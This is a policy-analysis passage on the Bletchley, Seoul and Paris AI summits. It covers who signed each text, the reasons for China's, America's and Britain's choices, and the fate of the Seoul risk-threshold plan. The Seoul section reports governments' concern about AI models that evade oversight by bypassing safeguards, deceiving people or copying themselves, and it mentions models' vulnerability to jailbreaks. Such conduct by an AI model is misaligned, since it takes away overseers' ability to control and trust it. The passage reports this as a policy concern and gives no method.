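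Others were more concerned about the lack of action than about China. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized a clear lack of steps towards regulation. Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer of the Indian IT company Wipro, approved of the plan for shared evidence but wanted "real teeth" by the time governments met in South Korea.

The critics are right that a government could sign the declaration and do nothing. But China accepted the word "catastrophic" when its own term, "unpredictable risks," would have been enough if it had only wanted to take part. This is some evidence that the signatories agreed the danger is real, though only modest evidence, because it is easy to accept a word that has no consequences. It is not evidence that they agreed on what to do.

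China's later behaviour is more informative. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) calls the results of the invitation "powerful" and reports that China's leaders now repeatedly praise Bletchley's role. Praise also takes little effort, and in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, cites the signature as part of China's good record. Singer's better evidence is a Communist Party decision on long-term economic and social policy, in which the party called for a system of AI safety regulation and linked it to national security. The party wrote the decision mainly for its own officials, so a wish to please foreign governments does not explain it well.

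The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and treats the Bletchley summit as one of several international occasions that helped it grow. Some of the Chinese officials who approved the signature in 2023 may already have agreed with the declaration's warning before the summit.

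## Seoul, May 2024: a statement on severe risks without China

The Seoul summit has two lists of signatories because governments met in two groups. The leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video on 21 May 2024, and ministers and senior officials from a larger group met in person the next day. China apparently had no opportunity to sign the leaders' Seoul Declaration. It took part in the talks that accompanied the Ministerial Statement but did not sign it.

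### The leaders' session

The hosts invited a small group to the first day: the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, plus the heads of organisations such as the UN and the OECD, according to Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*. Reports differ slightly on why China was absent. Nam wrote that China was not invited to this session, whereas Michigan Public (2024) cited the South Korean presidential office as saying that China did not plan to take part. Nam's version is probably right, because CSIS also reports that China was invited only to the ministers' meeting.

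In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes the summits' "twin tracks" as a strength of the series. The larger track includes China and helps governments reach a common understanding, while US allies use the smaller one for more detailed agreements. But six South Korean civil society groups complained of "an elite club of a few developed countries", as quoted in Inquirer's *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda*.

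The smaller group could agree on language that a wider one might have resisted. In the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders call for AI to help "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned human rights but not democracy. The leaders also support a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process.

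The leaders wrote almost nothing about severe risk in the Seoul Declaration. They referred to a "broad range of risks" and used neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". Anyone who cites the declaration as evidence that ten governments fear a catastrophe is relying mostly on its reference to Bletchley.

In a more practical annex on AI safety science, the same ten countries and the EU set out steps they might take together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and creating evaluations. They wanted a network of "key partners" built around AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They also wanted "appropriate research security practices", presumably to stop sensitive work from leaking to countries outside the group.

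### What the ministers called severe

The Bletchley governments had not defined the risks in any detail. Before the Seoul summit, a senior South Korean official predicted "noticeable progress" on this, and the prediction proved largely correct. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers described two ways a frontier model could pose a severe risk.

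The first risk is that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The ministers linked this risk to existing law, including the two treaties that ban such weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. Governments that had already accepted those duties could agree fairly easily that AI should not undermine them.

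The second risk is a model that evades human oversight. It might bypass its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without explicit human permission. The ministers wrote of a "capability or propensity" to do these things. These are different problems, because a model may be able to deceive its users without tending to do so, and a test of its ability would not show whether it tends to.

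This wording comes close to a sentence that negotiators had removed from the Bletchley draft, about AI systems that might seek influence and reduce human control. In Seoul, 25 of the 28 Bletchley countries accepted a more technical version of the same concern. It was a concern about future models, because those available at the time seemed incapable of much independent action. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute had just tested five unnamed models and found that none could do complex, time-consuming tasks without human supervision. All five were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, so misuse was a more immediate risk.

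The Ministerial Statement is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about how AI might cause harm, but narrower. The ministers did not name cyberattacks or disinformation, which the Bletchley governments had singled out. They also replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", which could cover harms well short of a catastrophe.

The signatories accepted a somewhat larger role for governments. Each recognised that it should establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in its own jurisdiction, and promote credible outside evaluations of any models developed there that could pose severe risks. At Bletchley, only the ten countries and the EU in the smaller leaders' meeting had endorsed outside testing in such terms. Most of the 17 countries that joined them in Seoul had no frontier developers to test, so they could easily agree to this.

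### The plan for thresholds

The most ambitious part of the Ministerial Statement concerns thresholds. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes these as points, set in advance, at which a developer must add further safeguards. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They also wanted to define the capabilities that could take a model to that level. They aimed to develop proposals before the Paris summit, about nine months later.

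Applying such a threshold requires two judgements. Evaluators would first estimate what a model could do without safeguards. If those capabilities put it above the threshold, they would then decide whether its actual safeguards made it acceptable. The ministers listed several factors that might matter, including how well safeguards withstand deliberate attack, how people might foreseeably misuse the model, where developers deploy it and how many people it reaches.

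Governments already had cruder thresholds, based on the computing power used in training. The US set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Belfield, and the EU at 10<sup>25</sup>, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation. Regulators can measure computing power before training starts, but they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or released it. Belfield therefore regards computing power as a useful stand-in for capability. The Seoul ministers wanted thresholds based on capability itself, which is harder to measure and much harder to agree on.

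Andrew Ng, who runs an AI venture studio, opposed having governments regulate models this way. He told a forum held alongside the ministers' meeting that "risks are a function of the application, not the technology", and recommended regulating particular uses instead (Philippine News Agency, *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*, 2024). His objection is reasonable for many harms, such as bias in hiring software. It is weaker for the ministers' first example, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any product that gives the public access to it.

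News reports made the plan sound firmer than it was. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI as Seoul summit*, wrote that the countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold", and the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described them as setting "red lines". The ministers had written only of a plan, an "ambition" and proposals "for consideration", and did not say what a government would do if a model crossed a threshold. Donelan, the British technology secretary, described a consequence only for the companies' thresholds. She said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

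Donelan was referring to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had signed the day before. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

### Who was there

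Twenty-seven countries signed the Seoul summit's Ministerial Statement, and a government did not have to attend the summit to sign. The official participants list, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes 20 governments. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 main participants on the ministers' day, the same governments except Italy. The Philippine News Agency report also lists 19 countries at that session.

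| | On the UK participants list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Ministerial Statement | 19 countries | Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria |
| Did not sign | China | Brazil, Ireland |

The eight absent signatories presumably sent their approval from their capitals, or took part in some way that neither list records.

The UK government's official programme, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes a ministers' session with representatives of 30 countries that were contributing to the International AI Safety Report. The signatories plus China, Brazil and Ireland also total 30. That may be a coincidence, or the organisers may have expected all three.

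### China in the talks

China took part, sending people from government, companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Landi and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) both reported the same day that China attended but did not sign.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements". It is wrong about the ministerial statement, since the British and Japanese lists of signatories both omit China. The author may have been thinking of Zhipu's signature.

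The most detailed Chinese contribution on record came from outside government. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, which had also been at Bletchley, spoke in the ministers' session on safety. Tse called for international red lines, continuous testing in every country that develops frontier AI, and shared protocols for responding when a model crosses a threshold. The ministers left out such protocols. Tse also mentioned a recent dialogue in Beijing where leading scientists had agreed on five red lines, which covered deception and autonomous replication. None of this binds the Chinese government, but Chinese experts were clearly familiar with the ideas in the Ministerial Statement.

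### Why China did not sign

Neither China nor the hosts seem to have publicly explained China's absence. The British government wrote only that it looked forward to "continued engagement". *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), a report for the state-owned China Daily, listed the governments that had adopted the leaders' declaration and mentioned Zhipu's commitment, but did not explain the absence or criticise the summit's texts.

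Outside analysts have mostly tried to explain why China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which came from a leaders' meeting that China did not attend. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) finds the reason "not entirely clear" and suggests that China may be reluctant to join arrangements it sees as Western-centric. Ritchie and colleagues write that China refrained from signing but did not rule out taking part in future. The leaders' format is enough to explain China's absence from the Declaration. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is harder to explain, and there are several possible reasons.

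The language on values is an obvious but weak explanation for China not signing the ministers' statement. The phrase "democratic values" appears only in the leaders' text. The ministers mentioned human rights and "shared values", but China had accepted human rights language at Bletchley.

The format may have contributed to China's absence from the second day's statement. The ministers described their work as building on priorities discussed on the first day, so China would have been endorsing an agenda from a meeting that had left it out. China had complained about "exclusive groups" in its AI initiative the previous October. Still, 17 countries that were not in the leaders' session signed the Ministerial Statement, including India and Indonesia.

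The threshold plan seems a more likely reason that China did not sign. China is one of very few countries with frontier developers, so agreeing to outside evaluations and shared thresholds could have affected its own companies. The ministers also wanted to share test data and write testing guidelines through their safety institutes, most of which belonged to the United States and its allies. China had proposed testing based on levels of risk, so it probably had no objection to the principle, but it may have been less happy about who would set the thresholds.

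Zhipu's signature fits this reading only loosely. Brookings suggests that Beijing approved it as a "trial balloon" to learn what would happen if leading Chinese companies signed such commitments, but offers no evidence that officials approved it. If they did, they were comfortable with a Chinese company setting its own thresholds, which is quite different from a government accepting thresholds that it would share with Washington.

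Poor relations with the United States are part of the background, but the American export controls were already in place when China signed at Bletchley. South Korea seems to have wanted China more involved. Its presidential office hoped that Chinese leaders might join later summits, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China declined another non-binding text in Seoul that September, on military AI and human control of nuclear weapons. China may have had separate reasons for caution about its nuclear forces, so that refusal is weak evidence of why it did not sign in May.

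Another possible explanation for China's absence from the statement is that it joined the preparations too late to negotiate the wording or get approval at home. On 20 May, two days before the ministers met, Nam reported that Beijing had only "recently confirmed" that it would send an official.

Of these explanations, Chinese unease about thresholds and tests designed largely by American allies seems the most likely, and lack of time seems almost as likely. There is little direct evidence for either. The record does not support the conclusion that China rejected the warning itself, since nothing it did or published around the summit disputes that AI could escape human control or help terrorists build weapons.

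### Brazil and Ireland

There is even less evidence about Brazil and Ireland. Neither is on the British or the Japanese list, so both probably stayed away, although the programme's figure of 30 makes this slightly uncertain. Neither seems to have given a reason.

Ireland signed the Bletchley Declaration individually but did not do the same for the Seoul statement. This makes little difference, because Ireland took part through the EU, as 21 other member states did.

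Brazil had no such representation. Eight other absent countries signed, so absence alone does not explain why Brazil did not. Its government may have disliked something in the text, or may not have dealt with the request in time. Brazil later signed in Paris and New Delhi, so it had not left the summit process.

### What became of the thresholds

After Seoul, the work on thresholds moved largely to the OECD, to which China, India and several other summit countries do not belong. In the summer of 2024, the OECD and its partners opened the *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, later extending the deadline for comments from 10 September to 1 October. Researchers also surveyed 166 experts. In November, Robert Trager of Oxford, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI and an OECD official presented preliminary results to an expert group, according to the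 group's summary, OECD (2025).

The governments do not appear to have produced a joint proposal in the about three months that remained before the Paris summit. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for that summit, quoted what the ministers had said about thresholds and listed thresholds among the challenges that still lacked coordination. The Paris Statement does not mention them.

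The OECD held a panel on thresholds on 7 February 2025, and its *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes another discussion at the Paris summit, which the OECD organised with Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). These were meetings of experts, and governments adopted nothing as a result. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and "ignored them entirely", which is slightly too harsh given these meetings.

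The companies did more. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all published frameworks for unacceptable risk, each with thresholds the company chose itself. The French hosts did little to encourage them, since the summit programme included no follow-up on the Seoul commitments, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

The full survey results came out after the Paris summit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) cites the Ministerial Statement as a sign of growing interest in thresholds, but says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on those questions before they met again.

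## Paris, February 2025: the statement that China signed

The Paris statement deals with energy, jobs, the United Nations and access to AI, and has one short paragraph on safety. The columnist Parmy Olson counted 799 words in it. China, which is missing from the Seoul lists, signed it, as did every member of the EU.

### Six priorities

The signatories affirmed six priorities, in terms so general that a government would have trouble violating them. They wanted to widen access to AI to reduce digital divides, and to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also wanted innovation without too much concentration of market power, a good effect on jobs, AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet", and better coordination of international governance.

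The statement also describes a few projects, the largest of which is a platform and "incubator" for public-interest AI. It is meant to connect existing public and private efforts and to support shared data, open tools, computing power and training. The Élysée version lists the platform's nine founding members in a footnote, including Kenya, Morocco, Chile and India, but gives no budget.

The participants noted that this was the first AI summit to discuss energy. They welcomed an observatory, run with the International Energy Agency, to study how much energy AI uses. France and two UN agencies launched a separate coalition on the same theme. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries, according to *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), published by France's Ministry for the Ecological Transition. The signatories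 also backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs and training.

The governance paragraph gives the UN a larger role than the earlier summit texts did. The Bletchley Declaration referred only to "existing international fora". In Paris, the participants reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both came from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted.

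### What is left of safety

The safety paragraph has three sentences. The signatories first accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Finally, they promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation and faked content) and to continue work on transparency.

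The word "risks" occurs only in that last sentence. "Catastrophic", "severe" and "frontier" do not occur, and the signatories do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Disinformation, a fairly minor concern at Bletchley, was the only specific danger that remained.

Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement also leaves out the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley, and the final version came out about a week before the summit.

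Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the statement "builds on the work" of the earlier declarations, which somewhat overstates the connection. Kazakhstan and Senegal, for example, had signed neither of the earlier texts. In Paris they praised two summits for helping countries cooperate, but they did not agree that AI could cause catastrophic harm. We therefore can't count all 61 countries on the later Paris list as supporters of the Bletchley warning. The Bletchley countries that signed in Paris did not retract anything.

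### Three versions of the text

Negotiators changed very little in the last two weeks. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January, and the Council of the European Union circulated another on 7 February.

| Part of the text | 30 January | 7 February | 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Existing work on AI governance | Participants take note of discussions elsewhere | Participants have worked "towards a mapping" of it | Participants take note of discussions elsewhere |
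| Safety paragraph | Three sentences | Identical | Identical |

The mapping sentence is odd because the final text goes back to the older draft's wording. Either negotiators added the sentence and then removed it, or the EU was working from a separate copy. The sentence may refer to the working group on AI governance that met before the summit, and some government may not have wanted to endorse the group's results. There seems to be no public explanation.

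The Élysée version also adds a footnote that links the phrase "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, an older UN process on digital policy.

The unchanged safety paragraph matters more because it suggests that the American demands mentioned by RUSI, to leave out existential risk, the environment and the UN, had little effect. The draft of 30 January, ten days into the new American administration, already omitted existential risk, and the final statement kept the environment and the UN. If Washington made all three demands, it got only the one that required no concession from the hosts. The omission of existential risk looks much more like a French choice than a response to American pressure.

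### What France and India wanted

France had explained that choice fairly openly. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, said in a podcast interview that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", as Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* reported. She told the news agency AFP, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," in a report that The News International ran as *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*. She also called catastrophic risks "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer.

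The hosts also wanted investment, and Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. He contrasted the American slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug", a reference to France's electricity supply. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a deliberate message of optimism. In a background paper reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2025), the Élysée asked first how countries could "massively develop" AI, and then how to ensure that nobody is left behind. It also wrote of European "sovereignty and strategic independence".

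France also had non-commercial aims. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment had discussed the case for resisting an American and British tendency to treat AI mainly as a security problem, since security-focused rules could leave development concentrated in a few countries. It also warned that France would have to show that its concerns were genuine and went beyond protecting French AI companies, which the investment announcements can't have made easier.

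India, the co-chair, cared most about access. In the opening address, published by the Prime Minister's Office of India, Narendra Modi argued that governance is "not just about managing risks and rivalries" and should ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. He called for open-source systems and unbiased data, and discussed cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes. He gave only a sentence to people who worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and replied that only humans hold the key to their shared future.

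The statement reflects both sets of aims, covering open models, help for developing countries, energy and jobs. It is not clear which government proposed which phrase. Modi also announced that day that India would host the next summit, according to the Embassy of India in Paris's *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

### The open invitation

Britain had capped Bletchley at about 100 people from some 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. CSIS thinks this made agreement harder but suited France's search for investors. According to IEU Monitoring, a steering committee with members from about 40 countries and international institutions met five times before the summit, and more than 700 people joined five working groups.

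The wider invitation changed who signed, though perhaps not in the way the word "inclusive" suggests. The table uses the later Paris list and counts Armenia and Türkiye as Asian.

| Region | Countries in the Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Countries in the Paris Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | 35 |
| Africa | 3 | 8 |
| The Americas | 4 | 6 |
| Asia, the Middle East and Oceania | 12 | 12 |

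Most of the growth in signatories came from Europe. The new European signatories outside the EU were Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Monaco, Norway and Serbia. The 27 EU signatures are partly the result of one decision, because governments that had just voted for the Union to endorse the text had little reason not to sign it themselves. Counting them as 27 separate judgements on AI therefore gives Europe too much weight.

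The gains outside Europe were smaller. Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, Egypt, Morocco and Senegal joined the three African countries that had been at Bletchley, and Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay joined from Latin America. Asia gained signatories such as Cambodia and Thailand but lost others, including every Gulf state if the later list is right.

The statement's wording was mild because so many governments had to agree on it. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) quotes Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, who said that finding the "smallest common denominator" among so many countries often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

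### Why China could sign

China had agreed to come to Paris before the Seoul summit. On 6 May 2024, during Xi Jinping's state visit to France, he and Macron issued a joint declaration on AI. They wanted governance that built on work at the UN and was flexible enough for a fast-changing technology, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Global Times reported that China was also willing to join the preparations for the French summit. When China did not sign at Seoul two weeks later, it was therefore not leaving the summit series, and it had about nine months to influence the Paris text.

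China also sent someone more senior to Paris than to Bletchley, where a vice minister had led its delegation. Xi's special representative in Paris was Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo. Zhang called for AI "for good", deeper cooperation on innovation, wider benefits and better global governance, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). He also invited everyone to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025).

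One of the two reasons Chinese officials gave fairly directly for liking the outcome was the UN's role. Three days before the summit, a spokesperson said that China hoped to advance the Global Digital Compact there (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025*, 2025). The signatories recommitted themselves to the compact's dialogue and scientific panel. China had supported a UN role in governing AI since its initiative of October 2023.

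The other is help for developing countries. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), Guo said that the summit "spoke highly of" China's work on a General Assembly resolution about building AI capacity. The assembly adopted that resolution by consensus in July 2024, with the support of over 140 countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). If Guo meant the summit's statement, he slightly overstated what it says. It acknowledges "the United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" but does not name China's resolution or praise anyone for it.

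Guo's point that the statement lists the Shanghai conference as a milestone was better supported. The reference was already in the draft of 30 January, so China, or someone with China in mind, had secured it early. Guo said the signature showed "our positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI".

The statement's support for open models probably helped persuade China to sign, though Guo did not link the two. He said in the same briefing that China wants AI technologies to be open-sourced. The signatories in Paris favoured "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves each government free to apply its own rules. China had defended open release at Bletchley, and by February 2025 it also had a commercial interest in it. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had attracted worldwide attention with a cheap model that anyone could use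 and copy.

The Paris Statement has none of the thresholds, outside evaluations or shared testing guidelines that the Seoul ministers wanted. The lack of thresholds may have helped China to sign, but that is an inference, and no Chinese official seems to have mentioned it. In Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, an attendee at several side events writes that the Chinese delegation saw the network of safety institutes as an American effort to set testing standards within the West and exclude China. If that account is right, a text without the institutes was easier for Beijing to accept.

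China did engage with AI safety in Paris. Several Chinese research institutions announced a new association for AI safety and development. At a side event, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, called it the equivalent of other countries' safety institutes, although Geopolitechs describes it as a loose network without a secretariat. Fu also said that Chinese scientists broadly agree with their foreign colleagues on AI safety, and that the International AI Safety Report had received much attention in China. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the safety commitments that Zhipu had signed at Seoul. The organisers added the two companies' names to a website two days before the summit without announcing it.

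China's signature is therefore easy to understand, but it is weak evidence of China's views on catastrophic risk. China had already signed a much stronger warning at Bletchley, so it did not need the hosts to remove the risk language. It probably preferred a text that gave the UN the central role and placed no obligations on its AI companies.

### A step backwards or a welcome change

Before the summit, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, had urged France to take the lead. Afterwards he told Davies that "appeasing words that lack substance" were "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". His institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had even asked countries not to sign the statement, according to CSIS.

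Tegmark objected partly because governments had dropped something they had already agreed on. Knott quotes him as saying that the text "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Olson reported that he also wanted governments to respond to the International AI Safety Report and to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into a duty to run safety tests before release and share the results. That is a lot to ask of a non-binding statement, though it could easily have mentioned the report.

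Others made similar objections. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the report, said that AI's major risks were close enough for leaders to take them "much more seriously" and that the summit had missed the chance, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity, but one of the topics he said it neglected was the need for democracies to stay ahead, and China was very unlikely to sign a statement that included that. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, complained to Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing.

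In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the same omission. They thought the "AI safety" rhetoric of the earlier summits, with its focus on existential threats, had been the wrong frame. The Paris text instead reflected concerns that many countries share about sustainability, human rights, inclusion and especially work. In their view, making AI benefit workers requires competition law, incentives for tools that help people do their jobs, and strong labour protections, which governments are less likely to adopt if they treat all AI regulation as a matter of safety. They also liked that the statement leaves countries room to regulate differently.

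They also sympathized with a point the American vice president, JD Vance, had made in Paris, that large AI companies often call for safety rules and those rules can keep smaller competitors out. This is a good reason to examine who would benefit from a particular rule, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

An analysis published by eTrade for all called the shift from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones "a leap forward". Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that policymakers had adopted the vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them.

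The statement does too little about immediate harms to be called "a leap forward". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, found nothing in it to hold companies "accountable for harms", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration not strong enough, says Ada Lovelace* (2025). David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms". Galissaire welcomed the energy observatory but thought that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". Even Tasioulas and colleagues put "a missed opportunity" in their subtitle, regretting that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

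Their argument is strongest against the idea that extinction should dominate every discussion of AI policy. It is weaker as a defense of what the hosts left out. The Oxford authors do not discuss the first severe risk on the Seoul ministers' list, a model that helps terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, which is neither science fiction nor about superintelligence.

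## Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign at Paris

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. The Trump administration was wary of international rules for AI and reportedly disliked the language about inclusion and sustainability. Britain complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. Neither government denied that AI could cause a catastrophe. The statement does not mention that risk, so refusing to sign it is little evidence that either government doubted it.

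### A text from before the inauguration

The Biden administration had contributed to the draft statement, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025). President Trump took office on 20 January, three weeks before the summit, and signed an executive order on AI within days. Pinsent Masons reported that his officials began work on a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies burdensome requirements. The statement's wording was nearly final by 30 January, so the new administration had very little time to renegotiate it and probably little desire to do so.

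Few people expected the United States to sign. Transformer published the leaked draft the week before the summit and cited its emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability as a likely obstacle. On 10 February, the summit's opening day, sources told Axios that the US was unlikely to accept the draft as it stood.

The US government gave no formal explanation at the time. A Reuters report carried by the cybersecurity news site Teiss said the US did not immediately give a reason, and the Law Gazette wrote that it declined to give one. The evidence for its motives therefore comes from a speech by Vice President JD Vance and a few anonymous accounts.

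### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on the morning of 11 February and did not mention the statement. In *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", with the US as the partner of choice for other countries, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of "ideological bias", that the government would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool of censorship, and that AI should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

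Vance's longest complaints were about European law. He objected to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because he thought it made American companies police opinions that governments regard as misinformation. He said the EU's data protection rules imposed endless legal costs on smaller firms, and that some had simply blocked European users. He warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

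He asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it, and invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. He objected to the kind of rules Europe was writing and to Europe applying them to American companies, not to all international arrangements.

Vance also warned against working with authoritarian regimes, which he accused of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He said a country that bought their cheap technology was "chaining" itself to "an authoritarian master". He named no country, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took him to mean China, which signed the Paris statement that day. No source reports that the US refused because China had accepted, and the US had signed alongside China at Bletchley.

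Vance said very little in the speech about how dangerous AI might be. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety", though he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones.

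Vance evidently thought AI could be dangerous if hostile governments had it, and he promised to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities that "threaten all of our people". He did not discuss models that escape human control or help terrorists build weapons, the two severe risks that the US had recognised in Seoul nine months earlier. He also neither endorsed nor disowned the texts his predecessors had signed. He gave safety a much lower priority than growth, but most of his speech is compatible with accepting the Bletchley warning in full.

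### What reportedly put the Americans off

An official from a country that signed, who was at the negotiations, said that language on multilateralism (governments making decisions together, often through the UN) had put the US off. *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, posted by Unique Tokens and apparently a copy of a Financial Times report, gives this account and points to the statement's priority of closer coordination in "international governance". The US presumably didn't welcome the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel on AI either.

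CSIS also reported American objections to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The RUSI commentary describes the role of the diversity wording as a matter of wide speculation, which is a fair description of the evidence. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that the US refusal was "unsurprising" because the administration was already blacklisting such terms at home.

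These accounts are anonymous or second-hand, but they overlap a good deal. They also fit the administration's public actions and the report in *The Times* that the US wanted the UN and the environment left out.

The newsletter International Intrigue, which had a correspondent at the summit, wrote in *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* that the Americans did not want to be "boxed into Europe's rules". The statement contained no rules, and some of it was quite close to what Vance wanted. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* noted that the statement, like Vance, expressed hope that AI would improve work. Both Vance and the signatories also worried about a few large companies dominating the market.

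The US and France also agreed on playing down risk. CSIS observed that the administration clearly shared Macron's preference for talking about opportunity, investment and lighter regulation. So the US refused to sign a statement that already treated safety the way it wanted. The remaining disputes were over who should govern AI, how much they should govern it, and some terms that had become politically unacceptable in Washington. None of this is good evidence of how likely American officials thought a catastrophe was.

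### Britain's explanation

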